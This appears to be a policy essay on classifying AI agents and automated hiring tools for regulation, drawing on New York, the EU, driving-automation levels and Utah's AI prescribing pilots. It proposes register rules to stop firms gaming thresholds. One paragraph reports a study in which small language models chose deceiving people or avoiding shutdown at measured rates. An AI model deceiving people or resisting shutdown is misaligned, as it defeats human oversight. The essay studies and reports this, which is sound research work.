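The 18 reports the students found could reflect very different rates of compliance. If the law covered half the employers, almost all of those covered ignored it, and New York might need to redesign it. If it covered a tenth, nearly half of those covered complied within months of the law taking effect, and the city could write to the other 21.

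Counting only the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York does not help much. They had 14 reports, so the rate would be about 10% if half of them were covered and 52% if a tenth were. The count of 18 is also uncertain. The students probably missed some reports, a few employers may have published one without having to, and the sample came from a list that included employers already known to have published audits.

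A bigger search has the same problem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track job applications. But tracking software does not always score candidates, and the law covers only some of the software that does.

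### Why the published audits may look too good

The audits employers publish may also differ from those they keep private. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine of them below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to publish it.

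Employers have a reason to withhold unfavorable ratios. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected candidate or a federal agency bring a much more expensive discrimination case. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The researchers could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool. The evidence of selective publication is indirect, but a regulator who averaged the published ratios might make hiring software look fairer than it is.

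The audits are also difficult to compare over time. Gerchick and colleagues found that New York had no public collection of the reports. They also found that some employers and auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier figures were lost unless somebody had saved a copy.

### The city checks the employers it can see

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, including poor-quality audits and doubts about auditors' independence, according to DLA Piper.

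That comparison shows that the city's review was superficial, but it leaves out employers that had published no audit. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Like California's interviews, the review covered only organizations that had already come forward.

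For the rest, the city relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. A rejected candidate usually can't know that software scored her application, let alone how much weight the recruiter gave the score. Even if she suspected it and complained, her complaint might not reach the department that enforces the law. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached that department.

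The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had few ways of finding any. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, and said its resources were limited. The city could also look elsewhere, as the Comptroller's staff did when they searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be using covered tools.

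The city may now be more willing to investigate. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department inquires.

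City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reported in August 2026 that New York, too, still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use and relied on agencies to report them. A city spokesperson pointed out that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The record could mean that agencies are using more AI, reporting it more fully, or both.

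### What a register of agents would show

In New York, an employer that decides the law does not cover its tool leaves no record. The EU's database under the AI Act should avoid part of this problem, because even a provider that claims an Article 6 exception has to register its system. If 400 recruitment systems appeared in the database and 390 of them claimed an exception, an authority would know where to start asking questions.

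The database will still miss providers that decide their system has no listed use. A company that sells a recruitment agent as a general office assistant would not register it, and neither would a company unaware of the Act. An authority could therefore count the providers that claim an exception, but not those that have misdescribed their system's purpose. A registered claim is also less informative than California's published withdrawals, which include the agencies' reasons.

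The database will be even less informative before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed dates over the Commission's plan to tie the start date to readiness. Some providers may register early, but until the duties apply, most have little reason to settle which class their systems belong to. A nearly empty database in mid-2027 therefore would not show that Europe has few high-risk systems, nor would a jump in entries the following winter show that companies had suddenly built many more.

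If a national register covered agents that can make payments above €1,000 and only 40 firms registered one, the other firms might have lowered their agents' limits, split one agent into several that each stay under the threshold, misread the rule or never bought an agent. The regulator could not tell from the 40 entries which of these had happened.

None of the systems in the California and New York cases was classified as an agent. Most produce a score, a ranking or a warning for a person to use, rather than taking a series of actions with tools. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how many agents a register would miss. The organizations also had different motives. A California agency had no audit fee to avoid and may simply have misread a definition, while a New York employer could be protecting itself from a lawsuit.

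But the gaps in both places came from letting the regulated party decide whether it had anything to report, and a register of agents could easily allow that too. New York's law is an especially close parallel because its scope depends on how much a person relies on the software, just as an authority taxonomy depends on what a person has to approve. Both depend partly on an office's working habits, which an outsider can't learn by inspecting the product.

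Agents could be harder to count than the systems in these cases. California at least knew which agencies to ask, and the students could search employers' public job pages. There is no comparable list of firms that use agents, and a supplier who receives a payment may not know whether a clerk or an agent sent it.

Agents that act on outside systems leave traces there. The firm's bank has a record of every payment, whatever the firm has entered in the register. If the bank could tell which payments software made without a person's approval, an authority could compare the bank's records with the firm's entry. New York has no such independent record of how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

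## How classes become fixed and change what is built

A register of agents could become misleading within a few years even if every firm filled it in honestly and none gamed the boundaries between classes. Developers might plan their next products around the classes, buyers might ask for a class by name, and every law or contract that mentioned a class would make that class harder to revise. Most of the evidence comes from psychiatry, universities, credit and cars, because agent taxonomies are too new to have much history.

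### Looping effects

Psychiatric diagnoses can change the people who receive them. In *Kinds of People* (2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a "looping effect" in which people change in response to a classification, so they no longer match the experts' description of them and the experts have to revise it.

Hacking's easiest example is multiple personality. Some psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, after a few sensational cases. The first patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists came to treat a large number of personalities as a standard symptom, and therapists encouraged patients to reveal more. In 1986 Hacking wrote confidently that there would never be bars for people with multiple personalities, the way there were gay bars, but in 1991 he visited one.

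Hacking doesn't think a name has this power by itself. The patients also had clinics, conferences and television talk shows, experts who vouched for the diagnosis, and a widely shared belief that childhood abuse caused it. For an agent's level to have a similar effect, assessors, sellers and customers would have to agree on what an agent at that level was like.

In *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, Tsou (2025) objects that people often react to a classification without forcing anyone to revise it. An HIV diagnosis changes a patient's life, but not what HIV is or how doctors test for it. A true loop requires many members of a class to change in a similar way, and the definition or experts' beliefs about the class to change as a result.

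The distinction is useful for agents. If firms lower their agents' payment limits to €1,000 to avoid an audit, the classification has changed the agents, but the regulator may not need to revise it. But if firms came to regard agents in the low class as officially safe, and so bought dozens each and stopped checking the payments, the class would no longer mean low risk and the regulator would have to redefine it.

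An agent wouldn't need to know its class for this to happen. In Tsou's example, after governments classified marijuana as an illegal drug, growers hid their plants and bred much stronger strains, and botanists had to adjust their own classification of the plant. The plants changed because the growers knew about the law. Hacking accepted that a classification can work through other people, such as the families of autistic children. With agents, those people would be the developers and owners.

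### How law schools changed under rankings

Organizations can react to a classification too. *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools every year. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder conducted more than a hundred interviews with deans, other administrators and professors, and also spoke to prospective students.

They identified two ways the rankings changed the schools. One was a self-fulfilling prophecy. A school might drop several places because of a trivial difference in its score, but some strong applicants would then go elsewhere, so the next year's students would have lower test results. Part of the score also came from a reputation survey, and respondents who knew little about a school could fall back on its previous rank. The other was commensuration, the turning of different qualities into one common measure. A school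 that trained local lawyers and a school that produced legal scholars were simply placed higher or lower on the same list.

Schools moved money and effort towards whatever the ranking counted. They offered more scholarships to applicants with high test scores, sent glossy brochures to people who might fill in the reputation survey, and had careers staff spend more time finding out whether graduates had jobs. Some schools gamed the figures, for example by steering applicants with low scores into part-time programs that the ranking did not count at the time. But much of the change was not gaming. Deans who thought the ranking was a poor measure still felt they had to respond, because students, donors and employers took it seriously.

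Interviews are a good way to learn why deans made these decisions, but they can't show how much would have changed without the rankings. The magazine ranked nearly every accredited school, so there was no similar group of unranked schools for comparison.

This study is the closest match for companies that build agents, since they would know their products' classes and could see their competitors'. But a law school always wants a higher rank, while a developer may want a high level when advertising and a low one when dealing with the regulator. Tesla, for example, promised investors robotaxis but told California that its software was only driver assistance.

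### Credit categories as social positions

Some classifications affect people who don't know about them. *Classification situations* (Fourcade and Healy, 2013) argues that a person's credit category is a social position in its own right, as sociologists have traditionally considered a job or property ownership to be. It affects what she can buy and on what terms, and therefore her chances in life.

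Fourcade and Healy separate categories that decide who gets a service from categories that set the terms for those who do. In the United States, fewer people are now shut out completely. Between 1989 and 2007, the share of the poorest fifth of households with a bank account for everyday transactions rose from 56% to 75%. But the gap in interest rates between people with high and low scores also grew enormously.

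Suppose two borrowers earn the same, but one has a lower credit score because she missed payments while she was ill. She pays more interest, so she has less money when her car breaks down and is more likely to miss another payment. That would lower her score again. The record treats each missed payment as her choice and leaves out the illness. Insurers, landlords and employers may also look at the score. Fourcade et al. (2017) add in *Categories All the Way Down* that people's positions in different markets may become more alike as those markets share scores, data and methods.

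She can fall into this spiral without seeing her score. In a 2009 survey that Fourcade and Healy cite, 56% of people with incomes above $75,000 had obtained a credit report, compared with 18% of those below $25,000. Their evidence does not separate the effect of a low score from that of the poverty that often comes before it. They also note that such scores are much less common in countries with stronger welfare states, so the harm depends on how much a society relies on them.

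Of the three accounts, this one applies most directly to software, because neither the agent nor its owner has to react to the class. If suppliers program their systems to accept orders only from agents with an autonomy certificate, a new firm's uncertified agent gets few orders and builds up little of the track record that an issuer might want to see. Meanwhile, an established firm's certified agent gets the orders and builds that record. After a few years, the certified agents might actually be more reliable, partly because they were certified.

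### What the driving levels encourage

SAE International's six levels of driving automation are the closest precedent for an agent taxonomy that changes what companies build. After three years of working with and interviewing people who develop the technology, Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) argue in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* that the levels, which engineers created for clarity, now benefit developers far more than the public.

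They object mainly that a scale from 0 to 5 makes more autonomy look like progress. It suggests that automation advances in a straight line, replaces human work one piece at a time, and ends with no human involved. Engineers then concentrate on sensors and computing power in the car. Detailed maps, connections between vehicles and better roads may do as much good, but they don't raise a car's level.

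The number also leaves out where a vehicle can operate. Stayton and Stilgoe point out that people call both Waymo's cars in Arizona and the slow shuttles on separate tracks at Heathrow Airport Level 4, although they have little in common. They would rather have developers describe the conditions a vehicle needs. They consider Level 5, which has no such conditions, an unattainable ideal. Waymo's chief executive said in 2018 that the industry might never reach it.

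In *Talking about automated vehicles*, Hopkins and Schwanen (2021) call the levels' intended and unintended effects "performative", meaning roughly that a description helps bring about what it describes. They argue that discussion of automated vehicles has followed the priorities of technical experts, and they want more attention to how transport differs from place to place.

In *Unsafe At Any Level*, published in Communications of the ACM, specialists in aviation and military automation make the more practical criticism that the levels describe what the machine does and leave the driver with whatever remains. At Level 2, the driver has to watch for rare failures and take over at once, although researchers have known since the 1950s that people are bad at monitoring for long periods. The article compares the driver to someone on a two-person team who never sees the instructions, may have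 to finish the job without warning, and takes all the blame if it fails.

This is strong evidence that Level 2 is a hazardous way to divide the work, but weaker evidence that the levels are to blame. Customers wanted these features, so car makers might have sold them even without numbered levels. The law may also have mattered more than the taxonomy, since Level 2 was the highest level that many American states allowed without formal regulation, according to Communications of the ACM.

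### The case for the levels

SAE International says its levels are meant to clarify what the driver has to do, help lawmakers and standards bodies decide which vehicles a rule covers, give engineers a framework for specifications, and provide a stable shorthand. It wants the levels to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative" and says that a higher number does not make Level 4 "better" than Level 3. It also advises against using the words "autonomous" and "self-driving".

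The standard also addresses some of the criticism about missing conditions. It assigns levels to individual features rather than whole cars, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for highways and a Level 4 feature for parking. A separate chapter explains the importance of the conditions in which each feature can work. Calling a car "Level 4" without specifying the feature and its conditions is therefore a misuse of the standard.

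These are good replies to the charge that SAE International ranked the levels by merit, but people can still read the levels as a ranking of merit. Most people who see the numbers 0 to 5 will assume that 5 is the best, and SAE International itself describes a "step-wise progression through the levels". Because SAE International also aims to help lawmakers, they will probably attach legal duties to the levels, which would then no longer be purely descriptive.

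SAE International also made it a principle that the levels should be consistent with current industry practice. This makes the critics' case harder to prove, because the levels may reflect what developers already hoped to build as much as they influence it. Interviews can show how developers talk about the levels, but not what they would have built without them.

People could misread the five user roles for agents in the same way, since a salesperson could easily present level 5 as the most advanced product despite its risks.

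### Why classes are hard to change

The driving levels quickly became standard. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a set in a 2013 report on legal questions. SAE International largely adopted it in January 2014 and added Level 5. The international association of car makers then adopted the German levels and added a matching top level. The American road safety agency had drawn up its own five levels in 2013 but later switched to SAE's. Revisions in 2016 and 2018 tripled the length of SAE's document, with more examples and more technical definitions, but hardly changed the structure of the levels.

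A classification can survive because switching to a better one would be expensive, which economists call lock-in. California treats cars as autonomous from Level 3 up, so a new definition of Level 3 could change which companies need a permit. Insurers might have to rewrite policies, and software that checks a car's level would need an update. Everyone would have to switch at about the same time or risk misunderstanding one another.

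Revision also breaks comparisons over time. The United States began coding deaths with ICD-10, the tenth version of the ICD, in 1999. To connect the old figures with the new, the National Center for Health Statistics took most of the country's death certificates from 1996 and coded them under both versions. For each cause, it then calculated

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

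A ratio of 1 means that the change made no difference to the total. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was about 0.70, because the new rules more often treated pneumonia as a complication of some other disease. For Alzheimer's disease it was about 1.55, mainly because ICD-10 included deaths that coders had previously put under another kind of dementia. Multiplying the 1998 figures by these ratios gives an estimate of what they would have been under ICD-10:

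| Cause | Deaths in 1998 (ICD-9) | Ratio | 1998 deaths, adjusted | Deaths in 1999 (ICD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | about 91,900 | 0.70 | about 64,000 | about 63,700 |
| Alzheimer's disease | about 22,700 | 1.55 | about 35,000 | about 44,500 |

Without the correction, deaths from influenza and pneumonia seem to fall by 31% in one year, and deaths from Alzheimer's seem to almost double. With it, deaths from influenza and pneumonia hardly change, and deaths from Alzheimer's rise by about a quarter. The ratio is a national average, so it may be wrong for a particular age group or region.

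American hospitals used a version of ICD-9 to record diagnoses until October 2015, 16 years after the country switched to ICD-10 for deaths. Congress had postponed the hospitals' switch in 2014. Their bills depended on the codes, so a mistake could cost them money.

A regulator could calculate a similar ratio for agents, but it would be less reliable because firms can respond to a new threshold, whereas the 1996 deaths recoded under ICD-10 had already happened. Suppose she raises the spending limit above which an agent needs an audit from €1,000 to €2,000. Her register has 600 agents in the low class and another 60 with limits between the old threshold and the new one, so reclassifying the same agents puts 660 in the low class, a ratio of 1.1. But a firm that had kept its agent at €1,000 to avoid the audit might now raise the limit to €2,000, and one that had paid for an audit at €2,500 might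 lower its limit to €2,000 to avoid paying for another. The low class would then contain more than 660 agents, and many of them could spend twice as much as before.

### Signs of the same effects in agents

The clearest sign that a taxonomy was changing agents would be a design document showing that a developer added or removed an approval step to reach a particular level. Another would be a procurement form, contract or insurance policy that required a particular level. Researchers could also check whether agents within each class became more alike after a scheme came into use, as law schools did under a common ranking. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have examined any of these.

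The schemes have started to converge. Safin and Balta, Liu and colleagues, and Singapore's IMDA all borrowed from the five user roles within about a year of the original paper, before anybody had shown that the levels predict how much harm an agent does. The driving levels also began to spread when one organization borrowed from another. But borrowing a scale is easy when nobody is obliged to use the framework it goes into, so this is not yet lock-in.

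The tiers at Dayos and the permission levels at ExxonMobil also provide some evidence from inside companies, since both affect what real agents may do. But each company wrote its own scheme and could change it at any time, so neither case shows how a developer would respond to classes set by someone else.

Agents' authority can also change for reasons unrelated to a taxonomy. For example, Anthropic switched to automated checks in August 2026 because users approved almost everything. A researcher who saw many coding agents move to a higher level that year could easily attribute the change to the taxonomy when user fatigue had caused it.

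Language models might also react to a classification more directly than marijuana plants do, because they learn from text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and varied only the material about AI systems. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one harmful, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The rate was 51% when about 1% of the training text consisted of extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, and 9% with extra documents about AI systems behaving well.

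On topics the extra documents had not covered, the good examples reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples made no difference. Much of the benefit remained after the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe.

If future training data contained thousands of documents in which "level 4 agents" stop and ask for approval, a model trained on it might be more likely to stop and ask when told that it was a level 4 agent. Tice and colleagues did not test this. Their models chose between written answers and did not use tools, and no scenario gave the model an authority class.

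## Designing a taxonomy that expects these effects

*Sorting Things Out*, by Bowker and Star, ends with three recommendations for designers of classification systems. Designers should accept that classifying means balancing the needs of groups that want different things from the same categories. They should keep the voices of the classifiers and the classified retrievable, so people can later find out who chose a category and who objected. They should also pay attention to what the system excludes and who decides what counts as "other". These recommendations come from historical cases rather than trials of competing designs, but each is specific enough to turn into a rule.

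Bowker and Star would leave some terms ambiguous on purpose, so that groups with different needs can share a scheme even if they could never agree on one definition. A regulator of invoice agents could let each firm decide what "a routine supplier" means, but she would have to define "approval" precisely because a firm's duties depend on it. A workable rule would be to list the terms left open and make sure that none of them decides an agent's class. She would still be unable to compare firms on anything that depends on those terms.

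To preserve a record of who influenced each class boundary, she could publish a dated note with it. The note for the €1,000 limit might record only that an official picked a round number and that two trade associations had asked for €5,000. From that, her successor would know that the figure is safe to change. But officials may write bland notes if they know the public will read them, and Bowker and Star warn, with the nurses in mind, that visibility is not always good.

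To keep track of what a taxonomy excludes, a named official has to read the entries under "other". All three rules make a taxonomy easier to correct, but they don't change what a firm gains by staying just under a threshold.

### Duties that rise gradually

If crossing €1,000 costs a firm €15,000 a year, a firm that wants a slightly higher limit will stop at the line. The regulator could instead impose duties that cost €10 a year for each euro of limit above €1,000. A firm that saves €20 in clerks' time on each of those euros still keeps half of the saving, so it has no reason to stop. If v is the saving per euro, r the cost of the duties per euro, T the boundary and L the limit the firm wants, then

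yearly gain from crossing = (v − r) × (L − T)

This is positive whenever v is greater than r, however close L is to the line.

| Limit the firm wants | Saving from going above €1,000 | Flat duty, and what the firm does | Gradual duty, and what the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,400 | €8,000 | €15,000; stays at €1,000 | €4,000; sets €1,400 |
| €2,500 | €30,000 | €15,000; sets €2,500 | €15,000; sets €2,500 |
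| €5,000 | €80,000 | €15,000; sets €5,000 | €40,000; sets €5,000 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, 150 bunched at €1,000 although they wanted limits of up to €1,750. Under the gradual duty they would register the limits they wanted, so the register would be more accurate. But their agents would also have more authority, with limits €375 higher on average. A regulator who cares more about preventing losses than about accurate records could reasonably keep the flat rule.

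Some bunching would remain. A firm with few bills might save only €5 for each extra euro of limit, less than the duty costs, so it would still stop at the line. Gradual duties also do little against gaming. If paying in instalments costs €3,000 a year, it is worthwhile for any firm that wants a limit above €1,300, compared with €1,150 under the flat rule. A firm that wants a €5,000 limit would save €37,000 by gaming, compared with €12,000 under the flat rule. Capping the duty at €15,000, which a firm would reach at a limit of €2,500, removes this extra incentive.

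Some duties are easy to scale, such as how many payments a firm must recheck or how long it must keep its logs. An audit is harder to scale because most of the work comes before the auditor checks any payments. She has to learn how the software works, get access to it and set up tests, whether the limit is €1,100 or €11,000. A licence is harder still, because a firm is either allowed to run its agent or not.

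A lottery would make audits gradual on average. The yearly chance of an audit could be

(L − 1,000) / 1,500

up to certainty at €2,500. A €15,000 audit then costs an expected €10 for each euro above €1,000. A firm with a limit of €1,400 would have a 27% chance of an audit. But it can't buy 27% of one. It pays €15,000 in a bad year and nothing in a good one, so small firms might need insurance or a shared fund.

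Firms might also lower their limits before the draw and raise them afterwards. Chrysler did something similar with the small model it designed to count as a light truck. According to Yew and colleagues, it imported them as passenger cars to get a tax break, then tore out the rear seats so the vehicles counted as light trucks under the environmental rules. The draw should therefore use each firm's highest limit in the past year.

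### Counting authority that agents hold together

To make it harder for firms to lower their registered figure by splitting up agents, the register could record the largest total that all of a firm's software can pay against one order without a person's approval. Four agents that each pay €1,000 of a €4,000 bill would then count as €4,000, and so would one agent that pays in four instalments. A firm that uses separate agents to read emails and make payments for security reasons would register the same figure as if one agent did both, so the rule would not penalise good engineering.

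The regulator could count by supplier and month instead. That would be harder to evade, but a firm that gets a routine €900 delivery every week would have to register about €3,600. Counting by order is easier on honest firms, though some firms would split their orders. Auditors could look for this by comparing each supplier's monthly total with the size of the individual orders.

A rule on payments by AI agents should cover all software that sends payments, because firms could otherwise avoid it by using a different technology. Yew and colleagues describe how some seed producers responded when the EU began regulating genetically modified organisms. They used radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. A firm could likewise have its AI agent write a list of payments and have an ordinary program send the money. But a rule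 for all software would also cover payroll and standing orders, which firms have automated for decades. The regulator would probably have to exempt fixed payments to fixed recipients, and firms could then try to fit other payments into the exemption.

Adding up limits still misses pairs of agents that can do together what neither can do alone, such as one that edits suppliers' bank details and one that pays into those accounts. The firm should therefore also list any software that can change the records its payment software relies on. Someone has to update that list whenever a department buys a new tool. A firm could also shorten the list by moving one of the agents to a subsidiary or contractor, so the duty to list should cover any software that acts on the firm's money or records, whoever owns it.

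### Checking the firms that declared nothing

California's follow-up interviews reached only agencies that had declared a system. A regulator of agents should draw her sample from a list that the firms don't write themselves, such as the national register of companies. If 5,000 wholesale firms have declared no agents and she checks 200 of them at random, she might find six that should have. That would suggest about 150 such firms in total, although the true number could plausibly be from 55 to 320. She also needs to check some of the firms that did declare agents, since their figures may be wrong.

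Hospital billing gives some idea of what such checks can achieve. Recoding showed that about a fifth of cases were in the wrong payment group, an error rate Medicare could not have worked out from the bills. But the evidence for deterrence comes more from the threat of prosecution than from routine recoding, since hospitals cut back on the best-paid pneumonia code only amid lawsuits and bad publicity.

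Deterrence depends on both the chance of a check and the size of the fine. A firm that hides a €4,000 limit saves the €15,000 audit but spends €3,000 on extra bookkeeping, so it gains €12,000 a year. If p is the yearly chance that an inspector catches it, the fine has to satisfy

fine > 12,000 / p

If inspectors check 200 of 5,000 firms, each firm has a 4% chance of being inspected, so the fine must exceed €300,000 even if inspectors catch every offender they visit. If they miss half of those offenders, it must exceed €600,000. A fine that large could bankrupt a small wholesaler, and a court might be reluctant to impose it.

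Better targeting would allow smaller fines. Bank records could show which firms make several payments against the same order, and if inspectors caught a quarter of the firms that did so improperly, a fine of just over €48,000 would be enough. The regulator should keep some checks random, because targeting finds only the kinds of gaming she already knows about. She should also get the past year's payments from the bank before writing to the firm, or it will have time to tidy its records. At two days per check, 200 checks would keep about two inspectors busy all year.

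### A residual class that somebody reads

A register could have a class called "not elsewhere classified". A firm that used it would have to describe what its agent can do and explain why no other class fits, and an official would have to read each description within three months. If the class grew beyond, say, 5% of entries, the regulator would have to revise the scheme or publish the reasons for keeping it unchanged.

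A national percentage could hide a problem in one industry. In a register of 2,000 agents, 60 unclassified ones are only 3%. But if 45 of them are among the 150 agents that shipping companies use, the scheme does not fit 30% of that industry's agents. The regulator should therefore calculate the unclassified share for each industry too. Neither figure would draw attention to one unusual agent that controls a dam, so an official should immediately review any unclassified agent that could do severe harm.

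Choosing duties for this class is difficult. Firms will claim that their agents fit no other class if its duties are lighter than those of neighboring classes. Heavier duties will lead firms to put unusual agents in the nearest ordinary class, so the residual class will stay misleadingly empty. Duties near the middle of the scheme reduce both problems without removing them. The regulator may also be tempted to game her own rule. With the class at 5.1%, her office could avoid a revision by moving a few cases elsewhere. Publishing the descriptions, without trade secrets, would let outsiders notice such moves.

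### Recording approvals

To reveal hidden work, each firm could report four totals every quarter: how many approvals its software requested, how many its staff refused, how many approved payments a second person later reviewed, and how many hours this work took. A clerk who gets 60 large bills a day and has an hour to check them would appear as 3,900 requests and 65 hours. Dividing the hours by the requests would show that she has one minute per bill.

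A low number of refusals does not prove that a clerk is careless, so the reviews matter too. If a colleague rechecks 50 approved bills each quarter and finds four that the clerk should have refused, the firm learns of mistakes that her clicks and hours would not show. At four minutes a bill, the recheck takes a little over three hours.

Any of these numbers could become a target. If the regulator praised firms with a high refusal rate, clerks would start refusing harmless bills. If she worried about short reviews, they could leave each bill open on the screen without reading it. She should use the totals to choose which firms to visit, without setting a minimum for any total. The time of each click could stay in a log that only an auditor may open, which would protect clerks from managers who want them to work faster. But the firm runs the software, so this protection depends on enforcement.

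### Revisions with dates

Bowker and Star write that "the only good classification is a living classification," and they want classifications to retain traces of how people made them. One way to do this is to put a year in every class name. A contract that requires a "Class 2 (2027)" agent would then keep its meaning after the regulator changed Class 2, and anyone who read it in 2035 would know to ask what had changed.

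The law could also require a review every four years. If the scheme expired automatically, opponents could end it by delaying the review, so the old version should stay in force until the regulator replaces it. If she decides to keep it, she should have to explain why in public. Firms that like their current class will lobby her to keep the old version.

When the taxonomy changes, officials should classify a sample of agents under both versions, as American statisticians did with death certificates. A random sample of 400 would usually estimate the share of agents in a class to within about five percentage points. Firms will adjust their limits once the new rule applies, and a second sample a year later would show how much they had changed them. Insurers and software companies would still have to update their systems at every revision, which is a good reason not to revise the taxonomy every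 year.

### A class that changes with evidence

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system gains authority as doctors check more of its work. Much of the evidence for granting that authority comes from real patients. The autonomy certificates in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would also depend on evidence, but developers would supply it before anyone used the agent.

Nolla Health's system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. It examines photographs of an adult's face along with medical information, then picks from a list of approved treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself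 and a doctor reviews them afterwards, each day. After that, doctors review a sample every week. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts prescriptions instead of patients in the first two stages. The two counts would differ if any patient received more than one prescription.

Utah's AI policy office sets conditions for moving between stages. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage of such pilots. To advance, a system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are rules that block certain patients, such as pregnant patients. The company must report a serious adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full review. The office's general timetable is looser than the one in the press reports, with weekly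 reviews in the second stage and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third.

The return to full review is the most useful part of the design for agents, because most taxonomies have no procedure for reducing an agent's authority after it makes a serious mistake.

One hundred cases is a small sample, however. A system that doctors would agree with only 92% of the time in the long run has about an 18% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 cases. A system that misses a hard stop once in every 200 cases has a 61% chance of missing none in 100 cases, but only an 8% chance in 500. The office does refer to "hundreds of cases", which would be a better test. The 95% threshold may also be easy for Nolla to meet, since the company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations.

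Utah has already had to change one of its thresholds. An earlier pilot lets a system made by Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Under the original agreement, the system could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. In principle, 250 renewals mostly for blood pressure pills could have given it more authority over antidepressants. The Utah office now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs before the system can advance for that group.

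A company also has a reason to want lenient reviewers. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's encouraging early results came from a small sample reviewed by the company's own doctors, and that the state has begun an independent review. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of doctors overseeing its pilot. A company that pays for doctors' time would presumably save money by referring fewer patients to a human, although Utah says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by doing so.

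In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it about the renewal pilot and recommended suspending the program immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A doctor who checks one renewal at a time could approve every one and still miss this harm, so a high agreement rate would not rule it out.

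Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that, in designs of this kind, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, and intermittent review is also how the design saves doctors' time. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake can do before the next review. Acne creams are better candidates for later review than most medicines because an unsuitable one is likely to do less harm in the meantime.

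The state has since worked with the medical board through a new AI working group. It publishes the pilots' agreements on its website, along with the board's letter and the reply, so a future official can find out who objected and why. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months, covers only the services in the company's proposal, and requires all parties to sign any amendment. These terms prevent anyone from quietly expanding the system's authority, but officials and lawyers have to negotiate a separate contract for each company, which would be impractical for thousands of invoice agents.

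### The case for a simple scheme

Every measure described here adds a rule that firms can misread and officials must administer. California state agencies misunderstood a fairly short definition, and Liu and colleagues appear to have misapplied their own scoring guide. Complexity can also favor the firms that are best at gaming the rules. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that the EU's AI Act will add up to 17% to the development costs of affected systems. A large company can spread such costs over many products and hire lawyers to find the most favorable reading of each rule, while a small one may struggle to comply.

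A single threshold at €1,000 is easy to remember and enforce. The bunching it causes is partly a benefit, since some firms really do lower their limits. Gradual duties are therefore the easiest measure for a regulator to leave out, at least until there is evidence that the bunching does harm.

She has much less reason to give up joint counting or random checks. Without them, she would not know how many firms were missing from the register, or how many of its small agents were really parts of a large one. More elaborate duties would not help much if they depended on wrong figures.

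### A new rule for the invoice agent

The original rule required an annual audit for any agent that may pay more than €1,000 on its own. A regulator with enough staff to use all of the measures could replace it with this one:

- Each firm registers the most that its software can send against one order before a person approves the payment, using the highest figure from the past year.
- A yearly draw decides which firms need an audit. The chance rises from zero at €1,000 to certainty at €2,500.
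- Inspectors also check 200 firms a year at random, including firms with no entry.
- Firms report the four approval totals every quarter.
- A firm whose software fits no class describes it and enters the draw as if its limit were €1,750, which gives it a 50% chance of an audit.
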